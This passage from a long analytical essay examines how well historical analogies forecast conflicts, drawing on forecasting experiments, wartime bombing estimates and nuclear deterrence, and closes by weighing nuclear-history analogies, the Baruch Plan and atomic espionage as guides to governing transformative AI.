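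This 60% is the study's most impressive figure but also one of its least certain. It comes from only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Green and Armstrong also compared experts by years of experience and by how familiar they felt with similar conflicts, and when a small sample is divided in several ways, one division may well look good by chance.

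The result also doesn't show that a second analogy made anyone's forecast better. Experts who can list several cases may know more or have tried harder, and might have done well without the procedure. To find out, researchers would have to take experts who offered one analogy, press a random half of them for another, and see whether their forecasts improved.

Green and Armstrong found some support for using a rule, rather than the experts' judgment, to turn the analogies into a forecast. After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, which were 42% accurate. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, while applying the rule to the same analogies would have got 45% right.

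The rule uses only the closest analogy. When Green and Armstrong instead pooled all 210 analogies, in four different ways, accuracy fell to 39–40%. This is consistent with Clausewitz's preference for one thoroughly analysed case over ten superficial ones. But the pool contained only the analogies the experts happened to remember, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a complete set of past cases.

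### Experts, students and confidence

This matters because experts forecast conflicts poorly without help. In a companion study, which INFORMS summarised in *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), Green and Armstrong gave the same eight conflicts to undergraduates. The students were right 29% of the time and the experts 32%, compared with 28% for chance. In 1999, the political scientist Philip Tetlock similarly found that 20 experts did no better than chance at forecasting the outcomes of foreign-policy conflicts.

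Experience made no clear difference to the experts' accuracy. Those with less than five years of experience were right 36% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Green and Armstrong measured confidence by asking the experts how likely they would be to change their forecast if they spent more time on it. The expert who chose the bank takeover saw almost no chance of changing the answer, and was wrong. Overall, the 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate and the 35 low-confidence ones were 41% accurate. A 13-point gap between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in five, so it is safer to conclude that confidence didn't indicate accuracy than that confident experts were less accurate. That is still a problem for a government, which can't listen to every adviser equally and may well favour the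 one who sounds sure.

### Game theorists and role-players

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, so it seems well suited to forecasting conflicts. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) asked 77 people with an interest in conflict how accurate they expected different forecasters to be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for students who acted out the conflict, and, correctly, 30% for students who used only their judgement.

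| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |
| Students, unaided | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Experts, unaided | 106 | 32% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Students, role-playing | 105 | 62% |

Critics of Green's earlier work had suggested that the first five conflicts might not suit game theory. Green therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict: the dispute over the Euphrates, the CenturyTel bid and the employee's grievance. The game theorists' forecasts were more accurate on these three, at 39% compared with 26% on the first five, but role-playing students reached 63%. There is no evidence that the game theorists built formal models, so the result is stronger evidence against their judgement than against game theory.

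In the role-playing, which Green calls simulated interaction, students played the people in the dispute and acted out their dealings with each other. The decision they reached became the forecast. According to Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), 492 participants produced the 105 forecasts. Role-players beat game theorists in all eight conflicts. They beat structured analogies in seven and came two points behind in the eighth, the water dispute. When Green took the most common forecast for each conflict, role-playing was right in seven of the eight, and the game theorists were right in three.

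Role-playing may work because it reproduces the sequence of moves between the two sides, whereas an analogy gives only the outcome of a past conflict. In the artists' sit-in, union members occupied the most valuable room of a national museum to demand more generous public support. The students who played officials knew that the governing party was worried about the next election, and those who played union leaders believed that the public would back them. Someone who remembers how another sit-in ended learns little about how these beliefs would affect the bargaining. Role-players have to make an offer, hear the reply and decide what to do next. A forecaster working alone would have to imagine each reply and the moves that follow from it.

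The other results count against the explanation that role-playing is more accurate simply because it involves more people and more thought. Game theorists who spent longer on their forecasts were no more accurate. Experts who discussed their analogies with colleagues took 45 minutes and scored 42%, while those who worked alone took 30 minutes and scored 44%. However, Green did not test the explanations directly, for instance by having students discuss a conflict in groups without taking roles.

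Role-playing also failed fairly often. Only 29% of the groups reached the real outcome of the artists' sit-in, about the same rate as structured analogies, and 40% did in the CenturyTel case. Role-playing also suits some questions about war better than others. Students in a classroom can find out whether one side is likely to accept an offer, but not whether a regiment will hold its ground. Military wargames try to cover both by adding rules for combat, so their forecasts depend on those rules as well as on the players.

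### Reference-class forecasting

A forecaster can ask what usually happens in cases of this kind, instead of asking which past case is closest. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for this in 1993 with a story that Green and Armstrong retell. Kahneman was working with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel, and asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague with long experience of such projects to think of comparable teams. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team, which the colleague thought was probably below average, took eight years.

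The colleague already knew this when he made his first estimate, but he didn't use it until someone asked about other teams. Kahneman and Lovallo call reasoning from the details of the plan the inside view, and reasoning from similar cases the outside view.

A story about one project is weak evidence, but a 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross supports the same conclusion. They asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take, and most were too optimistic. Those who had first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish within their own estimate.

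The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed the outside view into reference-class forecasting, a procedure for large construction projects. The planner collects similar completed projects, works out how far each overran its budget, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. Suppose a city expects a tram line to cost £1 billion, and that of 50 comparable lines, 25 overran by more than 30% and 10 by more than 60%. The city should budget £1.3 billion if it will accept an even chance of overspending, or £1.6 billion if it will accept only a one-in-five chance. The planner doesn't need to know why the earlier projects overran, as long as the same causes still apply.

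This method suits tram lines because cities build many of them, measure the result in money, and mostly agree on what counts as a tram line. Wars are fewer, their results are harder to measure, and there is less agreement on which ones are comparable, so the success rate depends on which wars the forecaster counts. Wars, unlike tram projects, also involve opponents who study the record. If surprise attacks have usually succeeded, a careful enemy will prepare for one.

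A rough base rate can still correct a very optimistic plan. Since 1815, states that started wars have won about half of them, so a leader who plans to start a war and is 90% sure of winning should be able to say what makes this one different. The base rate is a reasonable starting point for an estimate, even when there are too few similar wars to settle it.

### How far the results apply to war

None of Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts was a war. Six were disputes over pay, jobs or business, one was the artists' sit-in, and the only one between states ended when Syria agreed to release more water. Forecasters had to predict what people would decide, such as whether nurses would accept an offer. Strategists often need to make the same kind of prediction about how an opponent will respond. But they also need to predict whether an attack will succeed, and Green and Armstrong didn't test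 either method on that.

The multiple-choice format made the task easier than real forecasting. For six of the eight conflicts, Green compiled the list of outcomes after the dispute was over, so something close to the actual outcome was always among the options. A government in a crisis has no such list, and the outcome may be one that none of its advisers thought of. The percentages also make the scoring look more clear-cut than it was. Five people rated how well each option described what had happened, and in three conflicts most of them thought no option matched it completely.

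The people who proposed structured analogies also ran this test of them, and later work has mostly used the method for other subjects. *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies* applies it to government policies, using forecasters with moderate expertise. RePEc, a database of economics research, lists a 2019 paper that uses it for long-term economic forecasts. Success in those fields would be encouraging, but conflicts are different because an opponent may try to outwit the forecaster.

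A better test with conflicts would not be hard to run. If the true gain from structured analogies is the 14 points that Green and Armstrong found, and it varies between conflicts as much as it did in their study, about 18 new conflicts would give researchers a four-in-five chance of confirming it at the usual 5% standard. Comparing two strategies takes far more wars, because each war shows the result of only one strategy, whereas researchers can try both forecasting methods on every conflict. Green has called for more research on unresolved conflicts, where nobody could recognise the ending or write the list of outcomes to fit it.

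## What happens to past patterns when weapons and opponents change?

New weapons can make an old pattern fail by changing what armies can do. Opponents can also make it fail on purpose, by preparing for what worked in earlier wars.

### How success wears off

Edward Luttwak (2002), in the talk *Strategy*, argued that victories in war provoke reactions. Neutral states begin to fear the winner and turn against it, and beaten enemies find new allies. A commander who keeps repeating a winning method will therefore reach a peak, which Luttwak calls the culminating point of success, and then decline, whereas a company with a good product can usually do better by selling more of it. Luttwak thinks Napoleon and Hitler both made the mistake of continuing past that point.

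Weapons can also lose their value by being too effective. In Luttwak's example, armies faced with an antitank weapon that no countermeasure can defeat give up tanks, which leaves the weapon without targets. More often, the other side finds a partial countermeasure. Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace*, a review of Luttwak's book, describes a cycle in which new technology gives a brief advantage, countermeasures appear, and engineers then look for ways to defeat them.

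The air war over Germany went through this cycle within a year. By 1942 the British knew that strips of metal foil dropped from bombers would fill German radar screens with false echoes, but they waited more than a year to use the foil, largely for fear that Germany would copy it. When they first used it, over Hamburg in July 1943, they lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%. German night fighters then learned to follow the whole stream of bombers instead of waiting for radar to guide them to a single aircraft. Over Nuremberg in March 1944 the British lost 95 of 795, or 12%. Nuremberg was the worst night of the campaign, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but the foil no longer protected the bombers as well as it had at Hamburg.

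Many opponents adapt more slowly than this. In 2010, American officials often claimed that American strength in conventional war was driving enemies towards guerrilla war and terrorism. Echevarria (2010) replied in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another* that most of these enemies had used such methods long before the American victory over Iraq in 1991. Changing how an army fights is hard for everyone, because it goes against traditions and domestic interests and may weaken the army against its other rivals. China's army, for example, has added advanced weapons since the 1980s but kept its basic doctrine of People's War. Echevarria expects opponents to refine their methods far more often than they reverse them.

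This is a good reply to Luttwak's stronger claim, that a course of action tends to turn into its opposite. It is a weaker reply to the idea that success wears off, because a refinement can be enough, as it was for the German night fighters. A more serious problem is that Luttwak's theory doesn't predict when the decline will come. If a method keeps working, a supporter can always say that it hasn't reached its culminating point yet.

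### Why protest movements began to lose

Some of the best data on changing success rates come from civil resistance, in which unarmed people use strikes, demonstrations and similar methods against a government. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow national leaders or win a territory's independence. Of those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Success generally means that a campaign achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

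The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010, a decline that these averages don't show. Luck probably doesn't explain it. Ninety-six such campaigns began in the 2010s, and even if only 60 had ended, a true success rate of 51% would produce a result this low less than 1% of the time.

Governments may have learned from earlier defeats. In 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on crowds demanding that President Milošević step down, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin there. Chenoweth says in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that authoritarian governments have since trained their forces to resist this impulse, purged officers of doubtful loyalty and borrowed troops from each other. Saudi Arabia, for example, sent troops to Bahrain. An earlier paper by Chenoweth, summarised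 in Waging Nonviolence (2017), describes subtler methods, such as keeping elites loyal and infiltrating movements to divide them.

In 2020, though, Chenoweth thought changes in the movements were a better explanation. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Organisers relied more on social media and street marches, and less on strikes, which do more economic damage. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe had risen from about a third to more than half. By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on the decline in defections from the government's side. The two explanations overlap, because a government that plants agents to provoke violence also changes the movement.

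The success rate of armed rebellions has been falling since the 1970s and was only 8% after 2010. Protesters' reliance on marches rather than strikes can't explain why guerrillas also lose more often, but stronger governments or less foreign support could.

Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time*, tested several explanations with newer data and a different outcome: whether a dictatorship became a democracy during a mass campaign for democracy or in the two years after it. They found that such campaigns made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, so the recent failures look like a return to normal after about thirty unusual years. The decline does not depend on one or two countries, since about ten failed campaigns after 2010 would have had to succeed to weaken it substantially.

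Dahl and colleagues' data don't support Chenoweth's account of the movements. Campaigns became smaller and less centrally led during the years when they worked best, and larger and better led after 2010. This conflicts with Chenoweth's figures on participation, but it doesn't settle the matter because the data record size on a scale with only six steps.

They also rejected repression as the main cause, on mixed evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, violent repression in dictatorships with mass campaigns fell from an average of 0.54 in the 1990s to 0.45 in the 2010s, which supports their conclusion. But state control of civil society organisations averaged 0.48 in the 1990s, 0.45 in the 2000s and 0.51 in the 2010s, so it tightened somewhat as the campaigns became less effective.

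Dahl and colleagues think the international setting is a more promising explanation, though they have not tested it. They suggest that as the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to protect friendly dictators from elections. Later, fear of terrorism made the United States value stability more, and China offered rulers another source of support.

They also found that for most of the twentieth century mass campaigns made leaders more likely to lose power, and that this effect disappeared around 2010. Removing a leader is closer to Chenoweth's definition of success, and the timing fits the idea that rulers learned to survive protests. Governments' learning may therefore explain much of the recent drop, while the international setting better explains why a ruler's fall so often led to democracy between the 1980s and 2010.

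Protesters learn too. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes how youth-led movements in Indonesia, the Philippines and Nepal drew on earlier uprisings in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh. Protests brought down the governments of Bangladesh in 2024 and of Nepal and Madagascar in 2025. In Madagascar a military coup completed the government's removal, so the campaign succeeded in ousting the leader but may not have succeeded if measured by democracy.

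### A formula for carrying findings over

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can transport a finding to a new setting. In their first example, researchers run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. They take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects according to how common each age group is in New York. In symbols,

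P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

Here x is the action, y is the outcome, and z is a circumstance such as age. "Do(x)" means someone imposes the action, as in an experiment, so the result does not depend on who would have chosen it. The star marks the new setting.

Suppose surprise attacks succeed 80% of the time against defenders without radar and 30% of the time against defenders with it. Radar then spreads from 10% of defenders to 90%.

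| Defender | Attacks that succeed | Share of defenders before | Share of defenders after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radar | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Radar | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| **All defenders** | | **75% succeed** | **35% succeed** |

Suppose surprise attacks succeed 80% of the time against one kind of defender and 30% against another. If the first kind falls from 90% of targets to 10%, the overall success rate falls from 75% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%) to 35% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30%). A planner who knew only the old average would be wrong by 40 points, even though surprise works as well as before against each kind of defender. A similar shift may explain why strong states that started wars won much less often after 1900. To find out, researchers would need success rates broken down by each suspected cause, such as whether the target had outside help.

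The formula works only if the effect within each circumstance is the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this condition can fail when researchers record language skill as a stand-in for age. If New Yorkers learn to read earlier than Los Angeles residents, people with the same skill in the two cities may differ in age and so respond differently to the treatment.

Owning radar can also be a misleading measure of a defender's ability to raise an alarm. On 7 December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft about 50 minutes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The officer who took their report assumed the planes were American bombers due from California. The Americans had radar but no reliable way to raise an alarm after a detection, so attackers' success rates against better-organised defenders would not have applied to them.

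Crowd size may have a similar problem. Chenoweth's rule of thumb is that governments almost always yield when 3.5% of the population joins a protest at its peak, although Harvard Magazine notes failures above that level in Bahrain and Brunei. In the 1980s, gathering a crowd of that size usually took long organising, but organisers can now do it in days using social media. If protests succeeded mainly because of the long organising, a crowd of the same size is weaker today.

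The weights also change if the action itself alters the circumstance. Suppose that 10% of defenders keep their radar manned at all times, but 50% man it once they notice an attacker preparing. The right prediction is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, because the outcome depends on how many defenders have manned their radar after the attacker starts to act. Planners who expect the enemy to react, as Luttwak advises, have to estimate the share of defenders who will have radar manned by then, and they can't get that from peacetime records.

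### Circumstances that nobody has observed

The formula gives no answer for a circumstance missing from the old cases. Suppose half of all defenders now have satellites that watch every port and airfield continuously, and the other half have only radar. If attacks succeed 30% of the time against defenders with only radar, the overall success rate is 0.5 × 30% plus 0.5 × an unknown number, so it could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. Records of ten thousand more wars without satellites would not narrow that range.

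Medical researchers often meet this problem. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) addresses it for patients with a particular history of drug use whom a trial had not covered. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) imagined a clinic that wanted to text its patients an offer of home tests for sexually transmitted infections. They removed the women from a real trial's data, although women made up 57% of the clinic's patients. Among the men, 53% of those offered home tests got tested, compared with 21% of those invited to walk in.

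The researchers could answer the question for men only, which doesn't help the clinic decide what to offer women. They could assume that women respond as men do. Or they could use other studies and expert opinion to model how women's responses might differ, and give a range of answers. Zivich and colleagues prefer the last approach. Assuming that women respond as men do is also a model, one that sets the difference at exactly zero, even though it looks less speculative.

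Their model was accurate when they gave it good outside information. But that information came from the women they had removed, so the test shows that the method works if the experts are right, not that experts usually are. Pearl and Bareinboim identify an even harder case, in which every cause might work differently in the new setting. No finding carries over then, so anyone using an old case has to argue that at least some of its causes still work the same way.

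### The bombing forecasts of the 1930s

British planners faced a problem of this kind after the First World War. German bombers had made 52 raids on Britain from May 1917, killing 836 people and wounding 1,982, according to the History of Government blog's *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). Earlier attacks, mostly by airships, brought the war's total to 1,413 killed. Planners expected the next war to bring far more bombers, but nobody had seen a large modern air force attack a city that was prepared for it.

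The planners calculated casualties per ton of bombs and multiplied that by the tonnage they expected. About 300 tons had fallen on Britain in the whole war and killed or injured 4,820 people, or 16 per ton. But raids on London had been much deadlier. One on 13 June 1917 killed 162 people and injured 432, about a fifth of all the casualties from the bomber campaign. The planners came to use 50 casualties per ton, about three times the national average.

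In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on preparing for war, considered an attack lasting 60 days that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, Germany would have had to drop 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, twice as much each day as it had dropped in the whole of the previous war.

Official estimates from shortly before the war were even worse. Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, a post on an air-power history blog, combines 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons a day for the next 59 days, and 48 casualties per ton, half of them fatal. This comes to about 2.1 million casualties. The post calls them all fatalities, but its own assumptions imply about 1.1 million deaths.

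Bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in all of the Second World War. About 6,700 died in September 1940, the first month of heavy night raids on London, whereas the 1937 forecast implied 300,000 a month.

The 1937 forecast's largest error was its estimate of 50 casualties per ton. Over nearly six years, Germany delivered roughly 70,000 tons, about twice what the forecast assumed for 60 days, and caused around 300,000 casualties, including slight injuries, or about four per ton. Germany also never came close to sustaining the 600 tons a day that the forecast assumed.

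In the early daylight raids of 1917, many Londoners stood in the street to watch, and they had no sirens or shelters. By 1940 they had both, many children had left the cities, and fighters guided by radar had forced the bombers to come mostly at night, when they aimed badly. The forecasts caused some of these changes by persuading the government to prepare for mass evacuation and casualties. This made the forecasts less accurate, but it is unlikely to explain most of the tenfold error.

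The planners drew on a recent war, as Clausewitz advised, but still made mistakes. They had few raids to work with, gave most weight to the worst ones and assumed that casualties would rise in proportion to the tonnage of bombs. They could also have learned from Britain's own bombing of Germany in 1916–18. British losses had been heavy, and intelligence teams that inspected the targets after the armistice found modest damage, but official accounts claimed much more and shaped the air force's doctrine for decades.

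A range would have been more honest than a single figure. With the national average of 16 casualties per ton, the 1937 forecast would have been about 580,000 casualties instead of 1.8 million. That would still have been too high, but the difference shows how much the forecast depended on the choice of raids. The choice also had political consequences, since fear of bombing was one reason British leaders wanted to avoid war over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

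### Nuclear strategy without precedents

The atomic bomb left strategists with even less precedent to learn from. Only two cities had suffered an atomic attack, both in Japan, which had no atomic bombs to retaliate with. Bernard Brodie, an American scholar of naval history, argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the main purpose of armed forces had previously been to win wars, but from then on must be to avert them. Diplomats were trying to put the bomb under international control, and Brodie described what would keep the peace if they failed.

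Brodie used history to identify what the atomic bomb had changed. On the best day of Britain's defence against German flying bombs in 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of 101, and four reached London. That was a triumph against ordinary explosives, but it would have been a catastrophe if the four had been atomic bombs. Since no defence was likely to do much better, Brodie concluded that safety depended on deterring attacks by being able to strike back after one.

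Some thinkers went further and decided that history could no longer provide any precedents, as Strachan (2022) recounts in *Michael Howard*. In the 1950s, political scientists began to challenge the historical approach that had dominated the study of war since Clausewitz. Mathematicians and economists at RAND turned to game theory and to systems analysis, which compares combinations of weapons, bases and supplies by cost and effectiveness.

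The best-known example is a study of bomber bases that Albert Wohlstetter led at RAND in the early 1950s. The air force had asked for advice on building bases overseas, close to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter's team asked instead which system of bases would leave the most bombers able to retaliate after a Soviet surprise attack. The invented numbers below show how that change of question could lead to the opposite recommendation.

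| System | Bombers the budget buys | Destroyed on the ground | Left to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based overseas | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Based at home, refuelling overseas | 350 | 20% | 280 |

The same budget buys more bombers if they are based overseas, but far fewer of them would survive. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling, and the air force largely followed the advice.

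This result did not require evidence from a past nuclear war, because the main inputs were physical, such as flying times, blast radius and how long bombers take to get off the ground. The model was built from outside knowledge, like the one Zivich and colleagues recommend, and engineers could check much of it.

The historians' main objection was that the physical inputs could not show whether Soviet leaders would want to attack, or what a crisis might lead them to do. *Remembering Sir Michael Howard (1922–2019)*, by Heuser, Martin and colleagues, describes a 1967 lecture in which Howard told American air force cadets to judge combat by the political purposes it serves. A study that begins with a surprise attack leaves out the quarrel that would lead to the attack, and the chance to settle that quarrel by other means.

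Wohlstetter's defenders can reply that intentions are hard to see and can change faster than an air force can move its bases. RAND also did some historical research. Albert's wife, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, wrote a study there of how the Americans had missed the warnings of the Pearl Harbor attack among many misleading signals. Systems analysis was well suited to deciding where to put bombers but a poor guide to how likely a war was. Game theorists have no proven advantage at that either, since those in Green's experiment predicted real conflicts no better than students did.

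Howard agreed with the strategists that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace. In a 1981 lecture, he argued that societies had accepted killing, but not suicide, as an instrument of policy, so abolishing the weapons might make war seem usable again. Heuser also remembers him warning in that lecture that a nuclear power might attack a rival to stop it from growing too strong to beat.

### What the absence of nuclear war can prove

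Eighty-one years without nuclear use rule out only a fairly high annual risk of it, so people who credit deterrence and people who credit luck can both cite the record as evidence.

| Constant annual risk of use | Chance of no use in 81 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 2% |

Someone who initially thought the annual risk of nuclear use was equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should now put the probability of 0.1% at about 68%. Over the next century, a 0.1% annual risk gives about a 10% chance of nuclear use, and a 1% annual risk gives about 63%.

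Even a low risk would not prove that deterrence works. The great powers may have had little reason to fight each other after 1945, or leaders may have come to see using nuclear weapons as shameful. To separate these causes, we would need to compare the period with a similar one without nuclear weapons, and there isn't one.

Smaller conflicts provide a little more evidence. In three of Paul's six wars, the weaker side attacked an opponent that had, or probably had, nuclear weapons: the United States in Korea, Israel in the Sinai and Britain in the Falklands. Nuclear weapons clearly don't deter every limited attack. But we can't tell from these wars whether nuclear weapons deter attacks that threaten a nuclear state's survival, which is the question that matters most.

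Near misses are another source of evidence, but people interpret them differently. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The outcome looks like luck if another officer would probably have reported an attack, but not if Petrov's superiors would have waited for confirmation anyway. If there had been ten such incidents, each with a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war, the world would have had a 60% chance of getting through all of them. At 20% each, the chance would have been 11%. Historians can narrow these guesses by finding out which other safeguards were still working at the time.

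Half of the record also comes from the Cold War, when two superpowers held almost all the weapons and gradually learned how to manage crises with each other. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Risk estimates based on the Cold War would need adjusting for the new rivalries, and there has never been a crisis among three nuclear powers of similar strength from which to estimate the risk.

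## Which past cases are applied to transformative AI, and what do they show?

Nuclear weapons are the most common historical analogy for advanced AI. OpenAI's leaders have proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and others want a Manhattan Project for AI. Some writers look instead to small armies that conquered empires, or to steam power and electricity. These comparisons all rest on very few cases, so their value depends on whether the same causes apply to AI.

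### What people do with nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. Critics of this literature object that the two technologies are too different because software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that people use nuclear history in three ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

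People who study AI strategy borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability to describe exactly how competition over AI differs from the Cold War. One model in the review combines a nuclear arms race with a race for a patent. In this model, investing in safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. People also look for warnings in failed policies and use nuclear history to widen the range of options that officials will discuss. For example, a world monopoly on advanced chips seems less far-fetched to someone who knows that the American government proposed one for dangerous nuclear work in 1946.

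Hatz is right that concepts and options from nuclear policy can be useful whether or not AI resembles a bomb. But a policy's failure is a warning only if the cause of that failure is present again. Hatz also counts it as a useful warning when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI, as many have concluded about an "IAEA for AI". Researchers can reach that conclusion even if the two technologies differ, but they need to know why the policy worked.

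The 43 works mostly draw on the same few decades of one technology's history, so they don't count as 43 separate cases. Hatz also included only works that make recommendations for AI, so the review would miss researchers who studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend. The review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but not of how often it leads to good advice.

### The Baruch Plan

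Many of the warnings come from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented it on 14 June. He opened by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the Baruch Plan to a report that a State Department committee finished in March. The committee's technical advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would gain too much if the system broke down. Baruch kept the outline but left mining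 and refining to private industry, added punishments and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a rival one.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up late in a staged process | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
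| Punishment for violations | Swift and certain, possibly by atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union reveal its uranium and facilities while the Americans still had bombs and could withdraw. Gromyko's would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before they could be confident nobody else was building any. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

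Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have made agreement very difficult. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to give up the bomb. Stalin was determined to build one, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have stopped. Better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. Zaidi and Dafoe think that would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides.

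Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead. That is plausible, but if Stalin would have refused any plan, the unfairness of this one made little difference. The case therefore can't show that a fairer offer would have succeeded then, or that one would succeed for AI.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they studied only one case, and that a single large shock could have changed how it ended. They recommend studying the many decisions along the way more than the outcome. They found that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon seriously considered giving it up. By Clausewitz's standard, that is enough to prove it can happen. But officials were reacting to the destruction of two cities at the end of a terrible war. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI may not cause any visible disaster before governments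 have to decide how to control it.

People have drawn different lessons from the plan's failure at different times. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published after the Moscow arms agreements of 1972, offered that history as preparation for the next round of talks on limiting strategic weapons. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) applies it to superintelligent AI. The post criticises the hope of copying the most ambitious nuclear proposals, and suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The UN closed its atomic commission in 1952, and from 1957 the much weaker IAEA carried out a series of partial measures.

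The post may be right about monopolies, but timing complicates the comparison. The partial measures were more modest than the Baruch Plan, but they also came later, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On that account, partial controls on AI could fail as badly as a monopoly if governments try them before the leading powers see a shared interest.

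### Secrets and spies

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) has more projects to compare, because five countries worked on a bomb during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only the American project, which Britain joined, produced a bomb before the war ended. It succeeded six and a half years after the discovery of fission and cost $1.83 billion, about as much as the United States spent on nine days of the war.

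The comparison shows how far an early mistake can set a project back. German scientists mismeasured graphite's properties, decided it wouldn't work in a reactor and had to depend on scarce heavy water. The British made the same mistake until the Americans corrected them. Soviet scientists measured graphite correctly but considered only a uniform mixture of graphite and uranium, so a reactor seemed out of reach until their spies learned otherwise. The five countries also differed in money, safety from bombing and the number of refugee scientists they took in, so these errors can't fully explain the result.

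The project also provides a rare check on early forecasts of a new technology. In 1941 a British committee estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much. The committee came much closer on the force of the explosion, estimating about a quarter of that of the Hiroshima bomb. Scientists could calculate the physics, but they had no experience of building factories on that scale.

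Ord's main lesson for AI comes from Soviet espionage. John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the British committee's report in September 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied very detailed information on the plutonium bomb in October 1945. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Ord therefore argues that safety research has to proceed alongside work on making AI more powerful. Some people have suggested leaving safety until just before AI reaches human level, but in Ord's view rivals would be too close behind to leave time for that, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the secret American bomb laboratory.

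The advice is sensible, but the dates only partly support it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, nearly four years after Fuchs handed over the design. Spying saved it one to two years by the estimates Ord cites, so without spies the American lead would have been five or six years instead of four. The four-year lead that remained came from factories, uranium and trained people, which spies could not steal.

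How much an AI theft narrows a lead depends on what is stolen. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals them needs only computers to run the model, so the theft could wipe out a lead almost at once. A thief who takes a training method still needs chips, data and engineers, and might remain years behind.

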